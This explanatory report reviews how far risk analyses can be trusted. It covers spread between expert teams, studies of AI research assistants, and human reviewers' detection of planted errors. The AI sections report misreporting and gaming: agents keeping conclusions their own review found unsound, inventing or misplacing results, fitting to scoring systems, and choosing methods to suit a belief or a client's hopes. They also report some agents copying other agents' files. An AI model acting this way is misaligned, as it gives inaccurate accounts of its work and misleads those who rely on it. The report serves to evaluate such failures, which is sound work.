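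Estimates of the consequences also varied. When liquid ammonia spills onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. For the refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one considered only a partial rupture of the roof.

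These differences would matter to anyone deciding where to allow housing. If a pressurised tank ruptured in unfavourable weather, the lethal zone would be 570 metres by one team's figures and 3,800 metres by another's. In a population that the coordinators had deliberately made dense, an accident expected once in 100,000 years would affect 20 people by one calculation and 2,000 by another.

The teams agreed much more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All six that estimated frequencies put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. The seventh team instead counted how many independent events would have to coincide to cause each accident. It rated a failure of the ship's unloading arm as highly improbable because that would take more than three events, while four of the other six teams ranked it as the most likely accident. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that the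 count ignores how strong each barrier is. It also relies on the barriers being independent, which the two valves were not.

### Other exercises with the same plant

ASSURANCE followed an exercise from 1988 to 1990 in which 11 European teams analysed the same hazardous installation. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, report that the earlier exercise's results also differed greatly, but that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. Rae and colleagues report that differences of over three orders of magnitude were common across the European exercises, and that the largest reached six orders.

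A Dutch exercise had much closer results. *Benchmark risk analysis models* (Ale, Golbach and colleagues, 2002) compared five sets of methods and software on an imaginary plant. The participants were supposed to follow the "coloured books", the standard Dutch guidelines, and their results fell largely within a factor of ten of one another. The results differed more where the guidelines were unclear about the method. The shared guidelines probably explain much of the agreement, but a mistake in them would affect everyone's results.

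Even here, every participant departed from the guidelines at least once. The software sometimes required it, some participants found a rule impractical, and others disagreed with a rule on principle. Ale and colleagues did not expect the authorities to notice such departures in real reports.

In a later European exercise, described in Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007), *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*, safety authorities and risk experts from newer EU member states and candidate countries reviewed the same finished analysis of a plant that handled sulphur dioxide and ethanol. Their opinions varied at least as much as the results of teams that had started from scratch in earlier exercises. For one accident, the analysis gave a frequency of once in 10 billion years, while four reviewers preferred figures between once in 100 million years and once in 10,000 years. The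 consultant who had supplied the original frequencies replied that some of the reviewers' figures were unrealistic and probably had no data behind them.

The reviewers spent much of their time on accident frequencies and on formulas for the effects of toxic gas. They paid little attention to an assumption that staff would stop a leak within 20 minutes, or 30 if the gas sensors were out of order. When the group later tried times of 40, 60 and 120 minutes, the risk rose sharply, and Fabbri and colleagues concluded that the result was more sensitive to this assumption than to others. A reviewer from a related field with experience of emergencies could have questioned the 20 minutes without knowing the formulas.

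### Flaws in real risk assessments

Rae and colleagues compiled 78 flaws from published criticism, peer reviews of real risk assessments and their own experience as reviewers. They arranged the flaws in a "maturity model", with the worst at the lowest level. A risk assessment reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws assigned to the levels below.

| Level | State of the assessment | Typical flaws |
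|---|---|---|
| One: unrepeatable | Nobody can reconstruct how the analysts did it | Missing sources, scope or methods |
| Two: invalid | Flaws outweigh the uncertainty under study | Human error left out; models used outside their valid range; uncertainty unreported |
| Three: valid but inaccurate | Flaws are about as large as the uncertainty under study | Wrong probability distributions; false independence |
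| Four: accurate but challengeable | Competent people can still disagree | Disputed data; gaps in scientific knowledge |

An ideal level above these has no systematic uncertainty, but Rae and colleagues say no real assessment can reach it. Reviewers can use the order of the levels to decide where to begin. If the analysts didn't report which data or methods they used, there is no point in debating whether they chose the best probability distribution.

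The main check on the list comes from nine published peer reviews, on subjects from gluten in food and radon in water to nuclear reactors and the space shuttle. All but two of the 78 flaws appeared in at least one review, so nearly all occur in practice. The reviews cannot give error rates, because there are only nine and Rae and colleagues did not choose them at random. Rae and colleagues also used these reviews to build the list, adding an entry whenever they found a flaw missing from it.

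Rae and colleagues say that wrong treatment of dependence is the most common flaw they have seen in probability calculations, yet only one of the nine peer reviews mentioned it. Six of the nine criticised the treatment of uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. The other eight assessments may have handled dependence well, or reviewers may seldom notice an assumption that the report never states.

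Placing false independence at Level Three also seems too lenient. That level is meant for flaws that are "unlikely to dominate" the result, but Rae and colleagues describe an assessment that put the chance of a mechanical containment system failing when needed at 10⁻⁷², because it assumed that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. Twelve independent bolts would give that figure if each failed once in a million demands. If just 1% of each bolt's failures came from a shared cause, such as a bad batch of steel, all twelve would fail together about once in 100 million demands. The most absurd cases would still be classed as Level Two, because the model lists obviously unrealistic results as a flaw at that level.

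Rae and colleagues cite a study in which Suokas and Pyy checked the hazards identified at several chemical plants against accidents and incidents there in the following years. The analysts had missed a significant number of hazards. They were best at identifying physical failures and worst at identifying problems of management and design.

### Error or disagreement?

Teams can differ for reasons other than error, so their differences don't show how many errors they made. In ASSURANCE, the teams that assumed different pipe lengths were partly answering different questions, and they could have settled the length by calling the plant. The share of spilled ammonia that evaporates from water was not known at the time, so that difference belongs at Level Four. Using either of two reasonable sources of failure data is defensible if the report explains the choice. Leaving out valves and flanges that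 could leak is closer to an error, unless the failure data already include them.

The truck's unloading arm is harder to classify. The teams that left out trucks driving off with the arm attached may have missed a real cause of failure, or the team that included it may have guessed far too high. ASSURANCE had no correct answer to compare with, but accident records could help show which estimates were wrong. With ten deliveries a year, the highest estimate implies about two failures in every 10,000 deliveries, and the lowest implies one in about 67 million.

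A large spread still proves that some estimates are far from the truth, even when nobody knows which. If two estimates of the same frequency differ by a factor of R, at least one must be wrong by a factor of √R or more. That minimum error is a factor of about 120 for the truck's arm, with common assumptions, and between six and seven for the median accident in the second round. Rae and colleagues conclude more generally that if competent teams get very different answers, the method cannot be accurate enough to compare a plant's risk with a fixed limit. They still think risk assessment probably helps people design safer systems.

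A tenfold difference between an AI research assistant's estimate and one expert's is, on its own, weak evidence of an error, because experts often differ from one another by as much. A better test is whether the assistant used a method or assumption that no competent analyst would defend, or left out a cause it should have included.

Analysts can also report a defensible estimate with too narrow an error range. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an early exercise on the reliability of technical systems in which each team's stated error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. Any one of those estimates may have been reasonable, but an error range understates the uncertainty if it excludes the estimates other competent teams would have made.

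## What do AI research assistants get wrong, and how often?

AI research assistants often report conclusions that their own work doesn't support. In the broadest count so far, which covers scientific research tasks, about half of their analyses misused statistics. Nobody seems to have counted method errors in a representative sample of AI-written risk analyses. The models tested also range from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to OpenAI's much newer astra-6, so an error rate means little without the model and date.

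### Eight hundred research runs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 100 tasks built from published papers in seven fields of science. Each task described what researchers already believed and what remained open, but withheld the paper's method and answer. For every task, each model planned a study, searched the literature, ran code, wrote a paper and reviewed it without human help. A separate AI judge then checked the code, logs, data and report from each run and sorted the faults it found into 45 kinds. The table shows seven of these kinds, from results published in August 2026.

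| Fault | Share of 800 runs | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent noticed a serious flaw but kept its conclusion | 82.5% | 60% (Gemini 3.5 Flash), 92% (Qwen3.7-max) |
| Code did not do what the report described | 72.1% | 54% (GPT-5-mini), 87% (Qwen3.7-max) |
| Circular validation or another shortcut | 69.0% | 64% (GLM-5.2), 74% (Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3) |
| Statistical misuse | 51.9% | 44% (GLM-5.2), 71% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
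| Weak or missing comparison | 46.8% | 36% (GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3), 64% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Invented results | 15.6% | 3% (Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5), 36% (Qwen3.7-max) |
| Fitting to the scoring system, or leaked test data | 10.1% | 2% (GPT-5-mini), 17% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

Fei and colleagues define statistical misuse narrowly, as drawing conclusions without a significance test, a confidence interval or another statement of uncertainty. The hospital summary would not count as misuse under this definition, because it includes an interval. Its fault is closer to circular validation, in which an agent tests a claim on data produced by assuming the claim is true. For example, an assistant might simulate independent outages and report that the simulation confirms outages rarely coincide.

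The judge also applied the label to uncertainty figures that the data could not support. GLM-5.2 compared agencies that rate companies on sustainability, using 17 ratings of five companies. For some pairs of agencies, it reported a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, based on the only two companies both agencies had rated. Two points always lie on a straight line, so any two companies with different scores would have given a perfect correlation.

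Other cases are method errors that the 52% may not include. MiniMax-M3 calculated an experiment's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect, as 23% because it counted a factor of six twice. The standard formula gives roughly 8% to 14%. When the model reviewed its own paper, it praised this calculation as the strongest part. Gemini 3.5 Flash simulated the growth of dormant cells over a year with equations that fed back on themselves. The total reached 670 billion "arbitrary" units, and the model drew its conclusions from that number. In another run, the same model wrote that free zinc in healthy cells is 10 to 100 picomolar, but started its simulation from 0.46. This mismatch, which a comparison of the two figures could have caught, inflated the increase it reported for cancer cells by a factor of 20 to 200.

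The most common fault in the table is reporting a result that the agent's own review had found unsound. For example, one agent forecast how much energy a building's heating and cooling would use, and reported that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%. The neural network had learned so little that its forecasts were little better than always guessing the average. The agent called the comparison "uninterpretable" in its own review but left the 22.4% in the abstract.

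These rates may be too high. The judge was told to list 25 to 40 separate issues per run, and a program normally sent back any list with fewer than 28. This quota probably led the judge to count some faults that a reasonable reviewer would let pass. On 50 runs that human experts also labelled, 85% of the judge's labels matched theirs, and it found 81% of the faults they found. But the experts used the same rubric, and Fei and colleagues did not report agreement for each kind of fault. They also did not put human-written papers through the same process, so the 52% is not evidence that AI does worse than people.

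Invented results were 12 times as common in the worst model as in the two best, but statistical misuse stayed between 44% and 54% in seven of the eight models. Claude Opus 4.8, which almost never invented a result, was at 52%. The rates of misuse may be similar partly because weaker models do less that can go wrong (GPT-5-mini gave up early in 44 of its 100 runs). Still, it seems unsafe to assume that a model that rarely invents results also rarely misuses statistics.

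### Real numbers in the wrong place

When a number in an AI agent's paper isn't supported by the agent's work, it is usually a real number attached to the wrong result. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) took 256 numbers from 18 papers written by agents for Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. They searched the agents' saved files for the source of each number. After excluding settings and other numbers that were not results, they could trace 158 of the remaining 211 to the right source. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six were missing.

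Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers had the wrong source, after correcting for the extra easy-to-trace numbers in the sample. Their weighted figures also imply that between a quarter and a third of all reported results were unsupported, though this is based on fewer than 20 papers.

Many of the errors are ordinary mix-ups, such as an agent reporting a standard deviation as an average error. Another agent gave its new method the score of the method it was supposed to beat, and others presented the result of a single run as the average of three. One paper reported a cost multiplier of 1.57, but the only match for it was a log line showing that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. In the hospital case, the assistant might add the shared supplier to its model, run it again, and then copy the old run's 0.26% into the summary. A reviewer who only searched the saved files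 for that number would find it and accept it. On the labelled numbers, this kind of search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones.

Newer models did much better on the benchmark overall. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, checked whether each paper matched the work behind it, and 21 of 135 papers passed every integrity check. OpenAI's astra-6 wrote 11 of those, its sol-5.6 wrote six and Anthropic's opus-5.5 wrote four. No papers by the other six agents, which included opus-5 and fable-5, passed every check. Typical failures were claiming 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Open cheating, such as writing the desired result into the code, was very rare.

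OpenAI's agents ranked first, but the judge was also an OpenAI model and may have favored them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It also ranked OpenAI's agents first, but it passed 12 of those papers, while the original judge had passed six. The ranking of the companies therefore looks more reliable than the pass rates.

Opus-5.5 may also look better than it is, because it did well on the few headline numbers that the judge examined. A program that certifies only numbers it can clearly trace certified 14% of Opus-5.5's results, compared with 76% of astra-6's. The program misses many numbers that a person could trace, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat the idea that Opus-5.5 is overrated as a hypothesis to test.

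### One request, a hundred runs

A single good answer is weak evidence of how often a model gets that kind of question right. Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, sent each of 41 university data science questions to OpenAI models 100 times. They scored every answer on completeness, correctness and whether its code ran, then measured how much the scores varied. On their scale, 0 means every run scored the same, and 1 means half the runs got full marks and half got nothing.

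GPT-4o scored 0.99 on charts of medium difficulty and 1.00 on hard questions about fitting predictive models. A single run on such a question is close to a coin toss. It scored 0 on easy data preparation and 0.81 on hard data preparation, but the benchmark has only one hard question of that type. Some of the variation in chart scores also comes from strict marking, since an answer could lose points if its axes differed from those of a reference picture.

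On a question about testing whether an average equals 10, all 100 AI answers used the right test, but only 72 got the calculation right. A reviewer who checked only the choice of test would miss the errors in the other 28.

Ni and colleagues ran these tests between March and June 2025 on GPT-4o and three smaller models, and they don't claim that newer models are as erratic. Their method can still be used to check newer models, but repetition only reveals errors that appear in some runs and not others. An assistant that always treats the hospitals as independent will return about 0.26% on every run.

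Misreading statistical significance is a more persistent error. In *Artificial Intelligence and Dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude treated results on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold as different in kind, as many human researchers do. Giving the models the American Statistical Association's advice on p-values did not fix this, and newer or larger versions were not reliably better. In a risk analysis, an assistant that makes this error might write that a change of supplier made no difference because p = 0.08, even though failures doubled after the change.

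### AI models in place of experts

Risk analysts often have to ask experts for probabilities because data are scarce, and some now ask AI models instead. The nonprofit SaferAI did both for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the cyber-risk model mentioned earlier. Its simulated experts stayed within 6% of the human probability estimates on average, but you can't tell from that average that they sometimes failed to give a higher risk when the AI system could handle harder tasks. That is hard to defend, because an attacker's tool should not become less dangerous by becoming more capable.

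Other comparisons have had mixed results. A Delphi study collects estimates from experts separately, shows them one another's answers and reasons, and asks them to revise. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) used AI models as the panel, and their estimates correlated with known benchmark results at 0.87 to 0.95. In another study, five models rated cyber risks at 1.94 on average, while human experts rated them at 3.60.

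A high correlation shows that a panel puts things in roughly the right order, but its numbers can still be wrong. If every estimate were exactly half the true value, the correlation would be 1. Researchers also can't check the estimates for which a risk analyst most needs expert judgement, such as the probabilities of attacks that have never happened, because nobody knows the true values.

Agreement with human experts is even weaker evidence, because the experts may be wrong. In the ASSURANCE exercise, competent teams' estimates for some accidents differed by factors of hundreds or thousands, so an AI model could match one team perfectly and still be far wrong. AI models also learn from experts' publications and may repeat mistakes the experts share. Since the experts may be wrong, the gap between 1.94 and 3.60 doesn't prove that the models are, but an analyst who used the models in place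 of the experts would report much lower risks.

A calculation can be badly wrong even when its inputs are correct or nearly correct. If ten steps of an attack must all succeed and each probability is 6% too high, the product is about 79% too high. For the two valves with a shared maintenance crew, the individual probabilities were exactly right, but assuming independence made the answer wrong by a factor of eleven. Comparing the inputs with expert opinion cannot detect that error.

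### When every step is defensible

An analysis can also mislead without containing any error, if the analyst tries many reasonable methods and reports only the one with the most welcome answer. In the hospital case, suppose that defensible readings of the incident records put the yearly chance of an outage anywhere from 3% to 7%. If the hospitals are independent, the chance of exhausting the fund then ranges from 0.026% to 1.07%, a factor of about 40. An assistant that knows which answer the finance director hopes for could choose a reading that produces it.

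Miao and colleagues designed their experiment, published in July 2026, to observe this. Besides immigration and welfare, their agents studied whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received the opposite. All 160 agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with prompts that told them to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for a particular result.

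Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, and saw all its earlier results before planning the next round. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results on average. The gap grew over later rounds because the agents increasingly tried methods that suited their beliefs. It grew again at the end, when each agent chose one of its 100 models to report.

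In the immigration data, for example, an analyst can reasonably measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by the flow of new arrivals, and neither choice would look odd in a finished report. Using the share born abroad tended to give negative effects on support for welfare, while using flows tended to give positive ones. Agents with a favourable view of immigration were more likely to use flows and less likely to use the share born abroad.

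By the end, the two groups' estimates differed by 0.020 on average, which means they were two percentage points apart on how much support for welfare changes with each percentage point added to the immigrant share of the population. Among the 42 human teams, the gap was 0.028. The agents differed more than the humans in how strong they made the evidence look. Their Z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) were 5.7 apart on average, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

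Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The agents still reported opposite effects, with a gap of 0.008, or 40% of the original gap. The pattern also appeared when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the analysis, and when the instructions fixed in advance which effect to estimate.

The prompts probably made the effect stronger than it would be in ordinary use, because they gave each agent strong views and reminded it of its perspective at the start of every round. A client who mentions once that the fund ought to be adequate applies less pressure, though that may still be enough to have an effect.

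Most of the final analyses passed review (137 of 160 by AI, 31 of 40 by a human majority), but Miao and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude from this that the opposite findings came from sound analyses. Another AI agent had already checked the analyses for major errors and repaired faulty standard errors, so the reviewers didn't see the original versions. The human reviewers also agreed only weakly with one another (an AC1 of 0.30, as mentioned earlier). Individual human reviewers passed 69% of analyses on average, and the AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40.

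"Defensible" here means that most reviewers did not object to a summary. The main finding still holds, because the AI reviewer passed analyses from both sides at similar rates. Hidden errors could explain the gap only if they pushed each group towards its own belief without making either group's work look worse.

### What the m-value measures

Reading a report more carefully won't reveal this kind of selection, because the evidence lies in the analyses that the report leaves out. Miao and colleagues propose measuring it with an m-value (short for multiverse value), which shows how unusual a reported result is among the results that other acceptable analyses of the same data would have given. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones, then

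m = 2 × min(P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)).

The m-value compares a result with those from other acceptable analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with what the same analysis would give on hypothetical new data. An m-value near 1 means that the result lies in the middle of the range, and m = 0.04 means that only 2% of acceptable analyses gave a result at least as extreme in the same direction.

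For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues ran agents with favourable, unfavourable and no stated views, and kept every model the agents fitted. After an AI review, 4,392 models remained, of which 71% gave a negative effect. The middle 95% of their estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so a reader who saw only one interval would badly underestimate how uncertain the answer was. The whole set cost about $100.

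They then compared 897 analyses by the human teams with this set. If people had reported typical analyses, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. One team found a strong negative effect with a Z-statistic of −12.2, which looks overwhelming on its own, but its m-value was 0.03.

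Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. They may be right, but the analyses they used for comparison came from AI agents. The prompt told the agents to vary seven kinds of choice in every round, including the outcome, the sample and the statistical method, which is not how people work when they want to answer a question. The resulting set may contain many analyses that nobody would have chosen to report, which would widen the range and hide some selection. It can also leave out good methods. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried, and some of those may have small m-values because the teams knew something the agents didn't.

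The agents' analyses were also corrected and reviewed before the comparison, while the human teams' results were included as reported. A human team that underestimated its standard error would get an inflated Z-statistic and could end up in the tail because of that error, even without any selection.

Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with GPT-5.4, and the two versions agreed 93% of the time on whether a human result had m below 0.05. This is good evidence that the m-value doesn't depend on which model builds the set, but weaker evidence that the set is right, since models from different companies can miss the same things.

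For a risk analyst, the bigger danger is that the majority may be wrong. Suppose 98 of 100 agents treat the hospitals as independent and two include the shared supplier. The correct figure of 2.0% would have an m-value of 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 and look suspicious, while 0.26% would fall near the middle of the results. An AI review should remove the 98 bad analyses first, but a reviewer working from short summaries might not notice that they left out the supplier. A large m-value therefore doesn't show that a method was right, though a small one is a good reason to ask why an analyst chose an unusual method.

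### Ten published papers

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, November 2026) built its comparison set differently. It began with a pilot in which 150 agents, 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6, answered six questions about ten years of trading in a large US stock fund. The agents disagreed even though they had been assigned no beliefs. Whether they measured trading volume in dollars or shares explained 95% of the variance in their estimates of how fast it had grown. The middle half of these estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but no more than 0.25 among agents that had made the same choice.

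The pilot also gives reasons to distrust agreement between agents. Each of the two models tended to choose particular measures, so ten runs of one model are not independent. The agents also tried a narrower range of methods than human teams had in a similar study. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed the spread of results. The spread shrank sharply once the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but mostly because they copied those reports. In early trials, some agents found and copied other agents' files until Gao and Xiao isolated them.

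For the main study, Gao and Xiao therefore divided the work among four agents instead of relying on what many agents happened to try. One agent listed the choices that a published paper had left open. A second rejected invalid options and decided how to test for significance before there were any results, so it could not favour a method for its result. A third ran every remaining combination, and a fourth checked its work.

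They applied the procedure to ten papers from a leading management journal, with 1,755 estimates in total, and reproduced the original results of every paper. Under other valid choices, the published effect usually kept its direction but often lost its statistical significance. In seven of the ten papers, the finding kept both in at most 30% of the valid combinations, and in two of those seven it never kept both. Five papers included robustness claims that their own data did not support.

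Unlike an m-value, this procedure identifies which choice changes the answer. In one paper, 95% of the valid combinations agreed with the published direction, but only 3% were also significant. The difference came mainly from how related observations were grouped when calculating the standard error. The paper had grouped them too finely, which is like treating twenty readings from one pump as readings from twenty pumps. Gao and Xiao's second agent rated that grouping as invalid. If that rating is right, the paper passed peer review with a method error rather than a choice on which researchers could reasonably differ.

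An AI agent still produced both that verdict and the list of choices, and the pilot had shown that agents overlook methods that people use. An agent that didn't consider whether hospital outages could share a cause could run every combination on its list and still miss the one that mattered. Someone who knew which software the hospitals used could add a shared cause to the list.

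## How many planted errors do human reviewers find?

Reviewers of medical papers typically find between a quarter and a third of the serious errors that researchers plant in them. People who check small spreadsheets find between half and three quarters of the planted errors. Neither group was reviewing risk analyses, though a spreadsheet model is fairly similar to one.

### How the experiments work

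Researchers insert known errors into a document and send it to reviewers. The detection rate is the share of these planted errors that a reviewer identifies correctly. Researchers can't calculate this share for natural errors because they don't know how many a document contains.

A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms, which are objections to things that are correct. A reviewer who objected to every sentence would have a detection rate of 100% but wouldn't help anyone tell the errors from the correct statements. False alarms are harder to count, because the original document may contain real errors that the experimenters never noticed. Somebody has to check every objection, as Bianchi and colleagues did with the 316 items their AI checker flagged. The main experiments with human reviewers report only how many planted errors people found.

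Researchers also have to decide what counts as finding an error. A reviewer of the hospital summary might write that the committee should treat the simulation with caution, but that is true of almost any simulation and doesn't identify anything to fix. A reviewer who writes that the model treats outages as independent, although all 20 hospitals buy from one supplier, has identified the error. The question "Are the inputs realistic?" falls between the two, and a generous scorer might give credit for it.

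The success rate can differ greatly depending on whether a study counts errors noticed or errors corrected. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) asked 13 professionals to correct a spreadsheet. One formula took its value from the wrong cell on another sheet. Five of the professionals fixed it, and six more saw that it was wrong but replaced it with something that was also wrong. So 85% detected the error, but only 38% corrected it.

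### Three altered trial reports

The medical journal *BMJ* ran the best-known experiment on its own reviewers. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers, roughly half of those eligible, agreed to take part. One group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group had no training. Everyone reviewed the first paper before the training. Those who continued reviewed the second paper two or three months after it, and the third about six months later.

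Two researchers who did not know which group a reviewer belonged to counted the major errors each reviewer found, and their counts agreed closely. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Reviewers did worse on the minor errors, finding about one of the five in each paper, according to Houghton (2022) in *Keep calm and carry on*. The standard deviation for major errors was almost two, so it would not have been unusual for one reviewer to find a single major error and another to find four.

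Reviewers most often found the biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients that could favour one of the groups. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. These may be harder to find because a reader has to compare the paper with something outside it, as with the hospitals' supplier.

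Training helped a little. On the second paper, the two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors on average, and the control group found 2.13. By the third paper, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. Even just after training, reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors. A Cochrane review of such studies also concludes that training may slightly improve detection. Of the workshop attendees who answered a question about the training's effect, 81% thought their reviews would improve.

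Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group did so, compared with 76% of the control group. All three papers in the trial deserved rejection, so Schroter and colleagues could not tell whether the trained reviewers had become better at distinguishing good papers from bad ones or would have rejected more of both.

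### Did the reviewers really miss the errors?

Two earlier experiments had similar results. Godlee et al. put eight weaknesses into a paper that a medical journal had accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, and none commented on more than five, according to the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997). One group thought the paper was an ordinary review request and did not know about the study. They did no better or worse than the rest, which is some evidence that the low rates are not just due to reviewers making less effort in an experiment.

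For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper about a migraine treatment, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. About 200 replied. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who wanted a revision found 30%, and the few who would have accepted the paper found 17%. About two thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

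Counts of the errors reviewers report may understate how many they notice. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly reviewed a paper with eight planted errors for a *BMJ* experiment, apparently the one by Godlee and colleagues. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws, and offering a fuller review, which they never requested. She suspects that many other reviewers did the same.

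The objection is fair, but stopping early explains only part of the result. A reviewer who recommends publication has no reason to stop after three fatal flaws, and in both the *BMJ* trial and Baxt's experiment, reviewers who did not reject the paper found fewer errors than those who did. Most of those who did not reject it seem to have missed the biased randomisation.

Readers also miss errors that nobody planted. In a study summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, the organisers told 260 readers to look for discrepancies in a clinical trial report. The readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies, finding about two each on average. Some of the discrepancies were percentages that no whole number of patients could produce.

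Reviewers miss even more errors when the result is welcome. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, who sent 210 reviewers one of two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version where it had made no difference, and rated the methods higher in the version where it had worked, although the methods were identical. A finance committee that hopes its fund is adequate may likewise be less critical of the hospital summary if it supports that conclusion.

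### Spreadsheets with planted errors

Spreadsheets resemble risk models more than journal articles do, because one mistake in a chain of formulas can change the final figure. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes a 1999 experiment in which people searched a spreadsheet for planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors on average, and groups found 83%. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets in financial reporting, reports that individuals found 51% and 66% in two other studies by Galletta and colleagues.

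Bishop and McDaid planted 42 errors in a spreadsheet that calculated a payroll, office expenses and a five-year projection. Thirteen professionals, mostly accountants, corrected 72% of the errors, and 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58%. The professionals did better on formula errors (79% against 63%) and on entries that broke company rules given in the instructions, such as overtime pay for someone not entitled to it (85% against 65%).

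The professionals corrected 17% of the spelling mistakes and other clerical errors, and the students corrected 11%. Most of the professionals considered these errors irrelevant. In an earlier experiment with nearly the same workbook, Howe and Simpkin told students that it might contain such errors, and the students found 66% of them. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier workbook had ten clerical errors instead of four, but people seem to find many more errors when they know what kind to look for.

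People who inspected more cells corrected more errors, and coverage accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many they corrected. But people also missed errors in cells they had inspected. One formula used a spending limit of 7,000, although a note on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Nearly all the professionals selected the cell twice, yet only 38% corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula so easily that they didn't examine it closely. With only 13 professionals, the difference could be due to chance, but a reviewer might well stop reading a simulation once it looks familiar.

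Reading speed also affects how many errors reviewers find. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) recommends reading no more than about 100 lines of code an hour, and *Thinking is Bad* (2008) advises reviewers to stop after about two hours. At that pace, a 2,000-line simulation would take ten two-hour sessions. Many reviewers instead check whether the results look reasonable, but Panko knows of no evidence that this removes many errors or even catches the most serious ones. The hospital summary would have passed such a check because its average was right.

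The high detection rates for spreadsheets probably don't apply to method errors. Most of the errors in Bishop and McDaid's workbook were closer to slips, such as a formula that covered the wrong range of cells, and a careful reader could find them from the file alone. A spreadsheet that treats the hospitals as independent leaves out a cause but contains no wrong formula. Panko notes that automatic checking programs are weak at finding missing items, since a forgotten cost leaves no faulty cell. AI reviewers have a similar difficulty. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that no AI system found were all deletions.

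### Why three reviewers are not three independent checks

One remedy is to add reviewers. The detection rate in the first *BMJ* paper was 29%. If three reviewers worked independently and each had that chance of finding any given error, all three would miss it with probability 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.36. Together they would find 64% of the errors.

Like the hospital summary, that calculation assumes that reviewers miss errors independently, but reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same ones. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer finds 53% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer finds 5%. Each reviewer still finds 29% on average, but three reviewers together find 90% of the easy errors and 14% of the hard ones, or 52% overall. Ten reviewers would find 70%, compared with 97% if every error were equally easy to find. If every reviewer found the same 29%,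 adding reviewers would not uncover any more errors.

The experiments show such a gap. The table compares the results for three people with the rate expected if each person had the same chance of finding every error. The figures for program code come from an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono that Panko also describes.

| Experiment | One person | Three people | Three people, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
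| Panko, spreadsheet | 63% | 83% | 95% |
| Bishop and McDaid, students | 58% | 81% | 93% |
| Johnson and Tjahjono, program code | 23% | 44% | 54% |

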